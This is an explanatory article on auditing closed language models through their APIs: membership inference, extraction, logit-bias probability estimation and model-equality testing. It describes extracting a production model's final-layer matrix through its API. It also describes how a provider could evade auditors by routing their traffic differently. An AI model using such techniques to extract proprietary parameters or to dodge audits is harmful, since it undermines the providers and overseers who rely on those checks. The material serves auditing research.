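# Inferring what a closed generative model knows from its answers alone

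## What query-only access means and what it can be asked to show

A generative AI model is a program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a very large collection of examples. Companies that sell access to the most capable models usually keep the program on their own servers and disclose little about the training data. Customers send the model inputs through an app, or from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and read what it returns. Someone who can do only this, and cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), code or training data, has query-only access, which much of the literature calls black-box access. Researchers have built a range of tests that use this access to try to infer from a model's answers what its training data contained and how much of that data the model retains.

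Several groups want such tests. Authors want them for copyright suits, in which plaintiffs describe models as giant copy machines and defendants answer that models hold only statistical correlations (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). Privacy authorities want to know whether a model will output personal details. The makers of benchmarks, the standard exams for AI models, worry that their questions leaked into training, in which case a high score may reflect regurgitation instead of reasoning (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, *Uncovering the Tells*, 2026). Safety evaluators look for dangerous abilities, often with limited access and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). A company that deploys somebody else's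 model has to answer to its own customers for outputs whose origin it cannot inspect.

One invented case illustrates all of them. A novelist published a book in 2014 that sold modestly and drew a few dozen reviews. A pirated copy circulates online. The novelist wants to know how a commercial chatbot is connected to the book.

### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a chatbot's reply, the software repeatedly runs the model, picks a token and appends it to the sequence.

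The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". If the tester supplies a prompt, it also goes to the right of every bar. Software usually adds the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities.

A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 90% to each token in a row, which makes the probability of the whole passage about 0.5% at 50 tokens and about 0.0027% at 100. At 50% per token, a model would produce 50 tokens correctly about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A high probability for a long, distinctive passage is therefore unusual. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*,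 the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1 had a 35% chance of producing the exact continuation. The natural explanation is that the model was trained on the novel. But some text, such as a standard legal notice, is predictable even without training on it, so a tester needs a calibrated comparison with unseen text to tell the two cases apart.

The decoding method is the rule for picking each token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two common settings that modify the draw, temperature and top-k. A low temperature sharpens the distribution, and a high one flattens it. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Setting k to 1 leaves only the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding and gives the same continuation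 every time.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling affects which memorized text a tester can find. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that under greedy decoding, one continuation has probability 1 and every other has probability 0. If the model gives the novel's next word a probability of 45% and another word 50%, greedy decoding will always choose the other word. The tester will never see the novelist's sentence, although sampling might produce it often. Sampling can take many attempts, however. A passage with a probability of 0.1% turns up about once in a thousand attempts, and a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who has the weights can compute the same probability in a single pass over the text, without sampling.

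### What a tester can reach

That difference in cost is one reason to state exactly what kind of access is meant. The table below includes text-only and log-probability access, which are both forms of query-only access.

| Access | What the tester receives | What the novelist could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Generated text | Supply a page of the novel and count how often the next lines come back |
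| Log-probability | Generated text, plus probabilities for some or all tokens | Read how probable the model makes the novel's own words, if the interface scores supplied text |
| Weights | The model's parameters, and with them its internal activity | Compute that probability for every passage in the book, examine the internals, train the model further |
| Documents and training data | The data or records of it, source code, internal test results | Search for the novel |

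Lau and colleagues observe that commercial APIs expose little or no log-probability information, so outsiders usually have text-only access. The levels of access in the table also do not form a strict ranking. Someone who has the training data but cannot run the model can check whether the novel is in the data, but not whether the model will recite it.

Researchers define the standard labels for an auditor's access differently. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "black-box" for queries and outputs, "grey-box" for partial internal information such as token probabilities, "white-box" for the full system, and "outside-the-box" for documents and training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), however, applies "black-box" to an auditor who receives the probability of every token.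 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count training data as part of white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" for the access of a company that deploys another firm's model and has the logs and hidden instructions but none of the model's internals. Two reports of a "black-box test" may therefore rest on quite different evidence, and a reader should look for the list of what the tester received. Researchers also disagree about how much access an audit should have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the necessary minimum, while Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more.

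### The model and the product around it

A tester who knows the level of access may still be wrong about what they are testing. A commercial chatbot is a model inside a larger system, and the other parts of that system change the answers.

Hidden instructions are one such part. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user did not write), and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which covers some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used when search is turned on. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently in the app and through the API.

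Search tools are a worse problem. If the novelist asks the app for the plot and gets a good summary, the app may have just fetched a review, in which case the summary is not evidence of what the model learned in training.

Filters can make a model seem to know less than it does. Google Cloud's developer documentation lists the reasons why one of its models may stop generating, including a safety flag, a match with a blocklist of terms, and "recitation", which it describes as a flag for unauthorized citations. If a passage breaks off after two lines, the model may have had no more of it, or a filter may have stopped the output. The API returns the reason in a separate field, which a tester should record, but an ordinary user of an app may see only that the text ended. Casper and colleagues point out that query access does not let anyone study input and output filters separately from the rest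 of the system. Providers can also update a model or route requests among several without notice, so two queries sent a week apart may reach different models.

Whether all this spoils a test depends on what the test is for. A bank that plans to offer the chatbot to its customers cares about the whole product, including the filters. The novelist wants to know what the model stored, and the filters make that harder to find out. Brundage and colleagues list access to production versions separately from access to versions with minimal safeguards, which only the developer can grant.

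### Five questions about one novel

People who ask whether a model "has" a book may mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. A text that was is called a member. Near-duplicates count as members because, as Cooper and colleagues explain, a scanned copy with different punctuation exposes the model to the same content. A novel therefore counts as a member even if the training data held only a pirated copy with typing errors. Lau and colleagues report that tests of single texts perform near chance on real training data, because developers typically train on most texts about once and the boundary between members and similar non-members is fuzzy.

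A tester can ask whether a developer trained a model on a particular collection, such as a publisher's catalogue, a benchmark or Books3, a pirate library of nearly 200,000 books that has figured in the copyright suits. This is often easier to answer than whether the developer used a single text, because the tester can add up weak hints across hundreds of texts. But the answer for a collection doesn't settle whether the developer used any one text in it. A developer may have used most of Books3 and filtered out a particular novel, or may have skipped Books3 and picked up the novel from another site.

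Extraction means getting a model to output a text that it memorized, and memorization means that the weights encode that particular text. A text can be in the training data without being memorized or extractable. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3 and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B was the exception for some titles. Given little more than the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the entire book. The novelist's book, a modest seller from 2014, is much more likely to resemble the books that were not memorized. If the novelist fails to extract it, it may still have been in the training data. Verbatim output is not always extraction either, because a model told to repeat a pasted paragraph will usually do so whether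 or not the paragraph was in its training data.

Here, a model "knows" a fact if its weights encode it and the right prompt can bring it out. A model can give a novel's plot, setting and heroine's name because its training data included reviews, even if it included no page of the novel itself. This ambiguity affected a test that Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) designed in *Speak, Memory* to detect books in training data. They took short passages from 571 works of fiction, masked the one name in each passage and asked for the missing name. One of the researchers, working from the passages alone, got none right. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 98% for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% for the first *Harry Potter*. Scores tended to be higher for books quoted on more web pages, with a rank correlation against Google results of 0.74 for works published before 1928 and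 0.37 for later ones. A high score could therefore come from a full copy of the book, many scattered quotations, or both.

For an obscure book the ambiguity should be smaller, because fewer substitutes exist. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) compared 12,916 books inside and outside Books3 and found that inclusion was associated with better scores on the same kind of test, especially for less popular titles. Sag argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the size of the reported gain is an artifact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The direction of the popularity effect is still plausible, and it suggests that the novelist would learn more by asking for the name of a minor character whom no reviewer mentions than by asking for the heroine's.

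One question is whether the model is withholding something, meaning that its weights encode information that its ordinary answers do not reveal. The word implies no motive. If the chatbot declines to continue chapter one, the model may lack the text, the developer may have trained it to refuse, the hidden instructions may forbid it, or a filter may have intervened. Safety evaluators face the same problem, with higher stakes, when a model fails to answer a question about, say, a pathogen. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on a released product can obscure what the model can do, and they suggest that seeing its written reasoning can help distinguish a refusal from a real limit.

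### Counting a test's errors

Most tests for membership end in a score, and the tester chooses a threshold above which to call a text a member. Two rates describe the result. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test correctly identifies. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. To measure either, a tester needs texts whose status is already certain. Here is an invented test on 100 members and 100 non-members, at three thresholds:

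| Threshold | Members called members | Non-members called members | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 20% | 1% |
| Middle | 45 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 45% | 5% |
| Loose | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80% | 30% |

Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the test in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half, so it ranges from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for a perfect test. Connecting the three points above to each other and to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.80.

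Despite that figure, the same test misses 55 members in 100 when it may wrongly flag only five non-members in 100. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) reports an average AUC of about 0.72 for its text-only method on 32-word passages, but at a 5% FPR the method caught about 15% of the members, where blind guessing would catch 5%. AUC can also rank two tests in the wrong order for a given purpose. Lau and colleagues compared two methods for whole collections. The one that needs log-probabilities had a slightly higher AUC than their own text-only method (0.961 against 0.952) but a lower TPR at a 5% FPR (70% against 89%). For an accusation of copying, the TPR at a low FPR is more useful than the AUC.

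The probability that a flagged text was a member depends on how common members are, as well as on the TPR and FPR. Members make up half of the texts in the table. Suppose instead that the novelist's lawyer applies the test at the middle threshold to 10,000 novels, of which 100 were in the training data. The test flags 45 of those 100 and 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Only one in twelve flagged novels is then a member, although the TPR and FPR have not changed.

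## Getting probabilities from an interface and confirming which model answers

Many tests of what a model has learned start from the probability it assigns to a text. A tester without access to the weights depends on what the provider's interface returns, and OpenAI's strongest models now return less than its models did in 2023.

### What the interfaces return

| Models | Log-probabilities of generated tokens | Alternatives listed per token | As of |
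|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | November 25, 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | Up to 20 | November 26, 2026 |
| Google: Gemini on the Vertex AI cloud platform | For some models | Several | July 2025 |
| Anthropic: Claude | No | None | September 2026 |

The split among OpenAI's models comes from reasoning, the working text that recent models generate before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability, temperature and top-p settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". (Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability.) Astra and 6.1 Sol do not accept "none", so their probabilities are unavailable outside the company. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, also rejects "none",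 according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a page on a software listing site. If the same rule applies to it, its probabilities are unavailable too.

Where OpenAI offers probabilities, its documentation page *Create chat completion* allows up to 20 alternatives per position but says the interface may return fewer. Actual behaviour has sometimes differed from the documentation. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned server errors for requests for two or more alternatives, while GPT-5.1 handled five. Another later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but still got errors from its mini version. A trial request can show whether the feature works before a tester designs a study around it.

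Google's support has also been uneven. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, and LangChain, which makes a widely used programming library, gives the range as 1 to 20 alternatives. But one developer who called Gemini 2.0 Flash with an ordinary API key got an error that the model did not support the feature (forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*). Another, using an older Gemini model, hit a daily limit after three calls. A third reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface left the settings out. These reports don't establish what Gemini 4 will return, but a single request to it would.

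In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (September 2026) count Claude among the commercial models whose users see only text.

When testing a particular book, it also helps to be able to supply the start of the model's answer, so that the model continues the novel's sentence instead of replying to a request about it. OpenAI's *Create a model response* (September 2026) explains that messages labelled as the assistant's are presumed to be earlier turns, so there is no guarantee that the model will continue a half-finished sentence. Anthropic used to allow such prefilling but dropped it for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

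The other feature is scoring, in which the interface returns the probability of text that the tester supplies. An older OpenAI interface could score a whole page of a novel in one request. OpenAI removed that option from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in October 2023 but kept it for two base models, which are trained only to continue text. As of August 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed both for shutdown on September 28. For their current chat models, OpenAI and Google document log-probabilities only for tokens that the model generates.

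### Reading a probability off

A tester can still score a passage if the interface lists alternatives, one token at a time:

1. Send the passage up to some point, with an instruction to continue it exactly, and request the maximum number of alternatives.
2. Look for the novel's real next token at the first position of the reply. If its log-probability is −1.61, its probability is e^(−1.61), or about 0.20.
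3. If the token is not listed, record an upper bound. When the least probable of the 20 alternatives has a log-probability of −7.2, the missing token has a probability of at most about 0.0007.
4. Append the novel's token, whatever the model generated, and repeat.

Scoring a 50-token passage takes 50 requests. The passage's score is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and if any are missing, the sum is only an upper bound. The usual failure is that a chat model opens with "Here is the continuation", which makes the first position useless for the test. The tester should check the replies for this before reading any numbers.

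### Undoing a known bias

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Some interfaces let the customer add a number to the logit of a chosen token. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 and applies them before sampling.

Adding b to a token's logit multiplies that token's weight by e^b and leaves the weights of all other tokens alone. The odds of the token, p/(1 − p), therefore also grow by a factor of e^b. If p′ is the probability after the shift, the original follows from

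odds(p) = e^(−b) × odds(p′)

Suppose a tester adds 5 to the logit of the novel's next token and finds that its probability is now 0.30. The shifted odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by e^(−5), about 0.0067, gives original odds of about 0.0029, or a probability of about 0.3%. The formula assumes a temperature of 1 and no top-p or top-k cut, and the tester needs to know the token's ID.

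The method was designed for interfaces that listed a few top tokens, because a large enough bias would push any token onto the list. It also works when the interface returns only text. If a token has a probability of 0.001, estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 25,000 draws without a bias. With a bias of 6.9, the token comes up about half the time, and 100 draws give roughly the same precision after converting the result back to the unbiased probability. The method requires a model that accepts a bias, and OpenAI warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. A bias of 100 is a quick way to check, since the model should then produce the chosen token almost every time.

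### Counting samples

With no probabilities and no bias, the remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count. If the real next word has probability p and the tester draws n samples, the share of hits has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the chance of no hits at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a word with a probability of 0.02:

| Samples | Standard error | Chance of no hit |
|---|---|---|
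| 10 | 0.044 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | Practically zero |
| 4,900 | 0.002 | Practically zero |

With 100 samples, the error is 70% of the quantity being measured, and reducing it to 10% takes 4,900 samples. If 100 samples contain no hit, the tester can conclude only that the probability is likely below 3%.

Zero hits also make the score impossible to compute, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Niu and colleagues add a small constant and give partial credit when the model produces a word with a similar meaning. Yi and Li use similar remedies. Both groups sample one word at a time so that the model's earlier output cannot skew later words. Partial credit makes the estimate more stable but changes what it measures. If the novel has "crimson" and the model keeps producing "red", the score rises even though the output gives no evidence that the model has memorized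 the author's wording.

Both groups drew 100 samples per word on research benchmarks but only 10 when testing commercial models, to save money. With 10 samples, a word with a 2% probability has about a four in five chance of not appearing at all, so the scores must depend mostly on the more predictable words and the partial credit.

A 32-word passage at 100 samples per word takes 3,200 draws. Newer OpenAI models reject the setting that returns several answers to one request, so each draw is a separate request that sends the prompt again. If each draw uses 200 input tokens and 200 output tokens, including reasoning, the passage costs about $8 on GPT-6.1 Sol at its launch prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, listed in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). It costs about $31 on GPT-6.2 Astra at the prices listed by TrustList. A study of 200 passages would cost roughly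 $1,500 on Sol or $6,100 on Astra. Niu and colleagues' full method triples the number of draws because it scores each passage in three contexts.

With a reasoning model, each reply follows different reasoning, which may include the book's title or a decision not to quote it. The hit rate is therefore an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced. It fairly measures how often the product gives the word, but it is not the next-token probability that researchers compute from open weights, so thresholds from their papers do not apply to it.

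Hidden settings can also distort the count. In the forum thread on GPT-5.2, one developer claimed that OpenAI had fixed top-p at 0.98 on some GPT-5 models. If so, a continuation in the excluded 2% would never appear, however many samples the tester drew.

### What earlier interfaces gave away

In 2024, two groups showed that log-probabilities and biases together could reveal part of a model's structure. Both relied on how the last layer computes logits. A language model summarizes the text so far in a list of h numbers, where h is called the hidden dimension, and the last layer multiplies that list by a fixed matrix to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is much larger than h, the logits cannot vary freely, just as points in three-dimensional space fill at most a plane if their coordinates are computed in the same way from two numbers.

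Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, sent many random prompts and recovered the full set of logits for each, a few tokens at a time, by using biases to push tokens onto the short list that the interface returned. They then counted the independent directions in the collected logits to get the hidden dimension, h. For under $20, they recovered the whole last-layer matrix of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to an unknown change of coordinates, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost under $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, put that model's hidden dimension at about 4,096.

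The last layer reveals neither the training data nor the rest of the network, so it wouldn't help the novelist find a book. But Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that the set of outputs a last layer can produce works as a signature. Changing only the hidden instructions alters the logits but not the signature, while retraining the whole model alters both. The signature would therefore have been a good way to confirm which model was answering.

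Carlini and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, which ended the cheap version of the attack. The limit on alternatives per token has since risen from five, as given in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), to 20. Testers lost more when later reasoning models returned no probabilities, though that may have had little to do with these attacks.

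### Checking that the model has not changed

A result about a model is of little use unless readers know which model produced it. Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Fixed names are safer, but the system behind them can still change. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI used to return a fingerprint of the system behind each answer, which helped customers notice such changes, but it has marked that field as deprecated.

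OpenAI also retires models, promising at least six months' notice for its main models, three for specialized variants and possibly only two weeks for previews. Niu and colleagues reported results on GPT-5-Chat in September 2026, but OpenAI had shut down that model, listed in its API as gpt-5-chat-latest, on July 23. Lawsuits last longer than these notice periods, so an opposing expert may have no way to rerun a test. A tester should therefore save every raw reply with the date, the exact model name and all the settings.

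To check whether two sets of answers come from the same model, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to both sources, several times each, and measures how similar the completions are, for example by the share of positions at which they match. The test statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

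If the averages are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.25, the result is 0.12. To see whether that is large, the tester shuffles the labels A and B many times and recomputes the result each time. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time, using an average of 10 samples per prompt. The alterations included fine-tuning (further training), watermarking and quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's own weights, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

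A closed model has no public weights to compare against, so the novelist's expert would have to compare the model with itself. One reasonable design uses 25 prompts unrelated to the book and 10 completions of each, collected just before the main test and again just after it. The expert should first compare two batches from the same hour to check that the test doesn't report a difference when nothing has changed. Even if the test finds no difference, the model may have changed slightly, since the test misses about a quarter of typical small changes. If the test does find a difference, it doesn't identify the cause, because it detects new hidden instructions as readily as new weights. Comparing a chatbot app with its API will therefore usually show a difference but reveal little about the underlying model.

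In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this kind of monitoring by requesting one token at a time and comparing its average log-probability across dates. They could detect a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Testers cannot use this method on GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

Resellers are a more obvious source of substituted models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claimed to pass requests on to models such as GPT-5, and found 187 academic papers that had used them. They audited three of the services in detail, and the services failed about 46% of the identity checks. Evidence from queries sent through a reseller therefore needs its own identity check, and buying access directly from the developer avoids most of the problem.

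### Testing whether one model derives from another

A company may build its chatbot on someone else's open model without saying so. If the novelist identifies that model and its training data is public, they can search the data for the book.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared how often a suspect model and a candidate parent chose the same next token. Even unrelated models agree on a lot of text, so the test used agreement with unrelated models as the baseline. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs that the test flagged were related, and it found 80–90% of the related pairs. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

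In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a way to get much stronger evidence. Models tend to remember texts from late in training better than earlier ones. If a developer shuffled its training data at random, an unrelated model should not systematically favour the later texts. The tester estimates the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the training data, then correlates those probabilities with the texts' positions in the shuffled order. Because the order was random, the tester can calculate exactly how likely a given correlation is to arise by chance, whatever the texts are about.

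They tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of an accidental match was around one in 100 million or less. They also tested text alone, without querying the suspect model. This took a few hundred tokens if they could repeat the last part of the original training on reshuffled data, and several hundred thousand if they could not. Either way, the tester needs the original training order, so the method mainly suits developers who want to trace their own models. A positive result also doesn't show what the second company added in its own training.

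### If the provider recognises the auditor

All these checks assume that the provider treats the tester like any other customer, but it doesn't have to. Requests arrive with an account and a payment method attached, and providers already inspect some traffic automatically. For instance, OpenAI monitors agent work on GPT-6 Astra for misalignment and can stop a conversation for review.

A provider could mislead an auditor by sending the auditor's requests to the advertised model and everyone else's to a cheaper one, and the auditor's tests would all pass. It could also substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined such tactics in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found text-only tests weak against them. If a provider diverts one request in ten instead of all of them, the squared discrepancy falls to about a hundredth, so a test that needed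 250 completions needs about 25,000.

Testers can make themselves harder to spot by using ordinary accounts and spreading requests over weeks. They can also run the equality test between a known audit account and an anonymous one, since a difference under identical settings would suggest special treatment. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that look like normal use, but it requires a genuine copy of the model for comparison. The risk that testers will be recognized is also one argument for the EU power to have logging switched off during an official evaluation.

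Anonymity helps less when the prompts reveal the test. The novelist has to send passages from the novel, and a provider facing a lawsuit over that novel knows which passages to look for. It could block them or route them to another model whichever account they came from, and an equality test on unrelated prompts would not detect this. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can certify which model is running, which would address substitution only if the provider agreed to install it.

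## Testing whether one text was in the training data

Suppose the novelist's expert has confirmed which model is answering and can estimate the probability it assigns to a page of the novel. That probability alone doesn't show whether the model trained on the page, because some pages are easy to predict without training on them, and a page full of invented place names may be hard to predict even after training on it. Tests of single texts therefore try to separate the effect of training on a text from how predictable the text already was.

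### Scores that use log-probabilities

The simplest score is the loss, which is the average of the tokens' log-probabilities with the sign reversed. For example, if the model gives the tokens of a hypothetical five-token sentence from the novel probabilities of 0.60, 0.50, 0.02, 0.70 and 0.10, the individual losses are 0.51, 0.69, 3.91, 0.36 and 2.30, and the average is 1.56. A low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. Other scores use the same probabilities but are meant to correct for how difficult the text is to predict.

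| Score | Calculation | Value here | Suggests membership when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average loss over all tokens | 1.56 | Low |
| Zlib | Loss divided by the text's compressed size (say 30 bytes) | 0.052 | Low |
| Reference | Loss minus the loss under another model (say 1.90) | −0.34 | Low |
| Min-K% | Average loss of the least probable K% of tokens (here 40%, or two tokens) | 3.11 | Low |
| ReCaLL | Loss with known non-members placed in front (say 1.87), divided by the loss without them | 1.20 | High |

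Zlib is an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well and also gets a low loss from the model, so dividing the loss by the compressed size keeps repetition from looking like evidence that the text was in the training data.

The reference score uses a second model to estimate how hard the text is for a model that never trained on it. This works only if the second model did not train on the text. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several reference models in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that most performed poorly. They point out that developers tend to collect everything available on the web, so independently built training sets overlap. If both models trained on the same pirated copy of the novel, the subtraction removes the signal the expert is looking for.

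Min-K% assumes that a text outside the training data will usually contain a few words to which the model gives very low probability, and that a text in the training data will contain fewer. The method is awkward to use through a commercial interface because it needs the probabilities of the least likely tokens, and a list of the 20 most likely alternatives gives only an upper bound on those.

ReCaLL relies on the observation that putting unseen text before a passage tends to lower the passage's probability more if the passage was in the training data. The tester has to score the passage twice, with and without the unseen text, and needs similar texts that were certainly not in the training data.

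### Scores that use only text

A tester who can't see the model's probabilities can still examine the text it writes. SaMIA, an early method, gives the model the first half of a text, samples several continuations and measures how many short word sequences they share with the real second half. N-gram coverage, a similar method, measures how much of the real ending the sampled phrases cover. Both take little compute, but a continuation that departs from the original at the third word rarely returns to it, so most of the second half goes untested. When Yi and Li replaced the word-by-word sampling in their own method, SimMIA, with long continuations like these, its AUC on 32-word passages fell from 0.70 to 0.56.

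Another test is a quiz in which the tester shows the model a real passage among several paraphrases and asks which one is the original. If the model picks correctly more often than chance, the tester takes this as a sign that the text was in the training data. But the model might also pick the real passage because it reads more like a novelist's prose than the machine-written paraphrases do, so a quiz needs control passages that the model has certainly not seen.

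Borrowing from ReCaLL, SimMIA scores the model's guesses for each word with and without a prefix of text known not to be in the training data, then averages the ratios of the two scores over the passage. Niu and colleagues object that a score near zero makes a word's ratio unstable, so their method averages the scores over the whole passage before dividing. In their tests on 32-word passages, dividing word by word gave an AUC of 0.52, and dividing at the end gave 0.755.

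### WPMIA step by step

Niu and colleagues call their method Word-level Probability Membership Inference Attack, or WPMIA. It dates from September 2026 and works as follows on commercial models:

1. Collect seven passages that were in the training data and seven that were not, all similar in kind to the target. Join each group into a prefix.
2. Split the target into words. For each word, prepare three contexts: the preceding words alone, the same words after the non-member prefix, and the same words after the member prefix.
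3. Send each context 10 times, with an instruction to return only the next word.
4. Give each returned word a weight of e^((c − 1)/0.1), where c measures how similar its meaning is to that of the true word and equals 1 for an exact match. The average of the ten weights is the estimated probability.
5. Add a tiny constant (10⁻⁸) to each estimate, take logarithms, and average them over the passage. This produces three averages: L₀ without a prefix, L₋ after non-members and L₊ after members.
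6. Compute the score (L₋ − L₊)/L₀ and call the text a member if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the novel's next word is "harbour". The model returns "harbour" twice, "port" three times and unrelated words five times. If "port" has a similarity of 0.8 and the unrelated words 0.2, the weights are 1, 0.135 and 0.0003. The estimate is about 0.24, and its logarithm is −1.42. If two more unrelated words had replaced "harbour", the estimate would be 0.04 and the logarithm −3.2. Under exact matching, the same miss would leave only the tiny constant, with a logarithm of −18.4. One such miss would move the average of a 32-word passage by about half a point.

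Now suppose the whole passage averages −2.0 alone, −2.6 after non-members and −1.9 after members. The score is (−2.6 + 1.9)/(−2.0), or 0.35. A passage whose averages barely change, at −2.5, −2.6 and −2.5, scores 0.04. The tester needs a threshold to tell whether 0.35 is high enough, and setting one requires more texts of known status.

A 32-word passage needs 32 × 10 × 3 = 960 queries. In practice the count was slightly higher, because punctuation marks count as words. Niu and colleagues tested three commercial models on WikiMIA-25, a set of short Wikipedia passages that Yi and Li built, using 120 members and 120 non-members:

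| Model | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% | $267 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% | $78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.663 | 22.1% | $241 |

The average true positive rate is 42%, and testing a text costs about a dollar or less. These figures are impressive for a method that sees only text, but there are several reasons for a lawyer not to quote them.

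Niu and colleagues had only about 113 non-members left after setting aside the prefix passages, so a 5% false positive rate means five or six false alarms. With five false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 10%.

The results also don't replicate well. Yi and Li reported an AUC of 0.867 for SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5, with a TPR of 51.3% at a 5% FPR. When Niu and colleagues reran SimMIA on the same model and benchmark, they got an AUC of 0.605 and a TPR of 6.2%. On GPT-5-Chat, their AUC was higher than the original, at 0.833 compared with 0.757. Random sampling is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap on Claude Haiku 4.5, since repeating WPMIA on an open model with new random draws typically changed its AUC by one to three points. Differences in prefixes or prompts might explain it, or a change in the service offered under the same model name.

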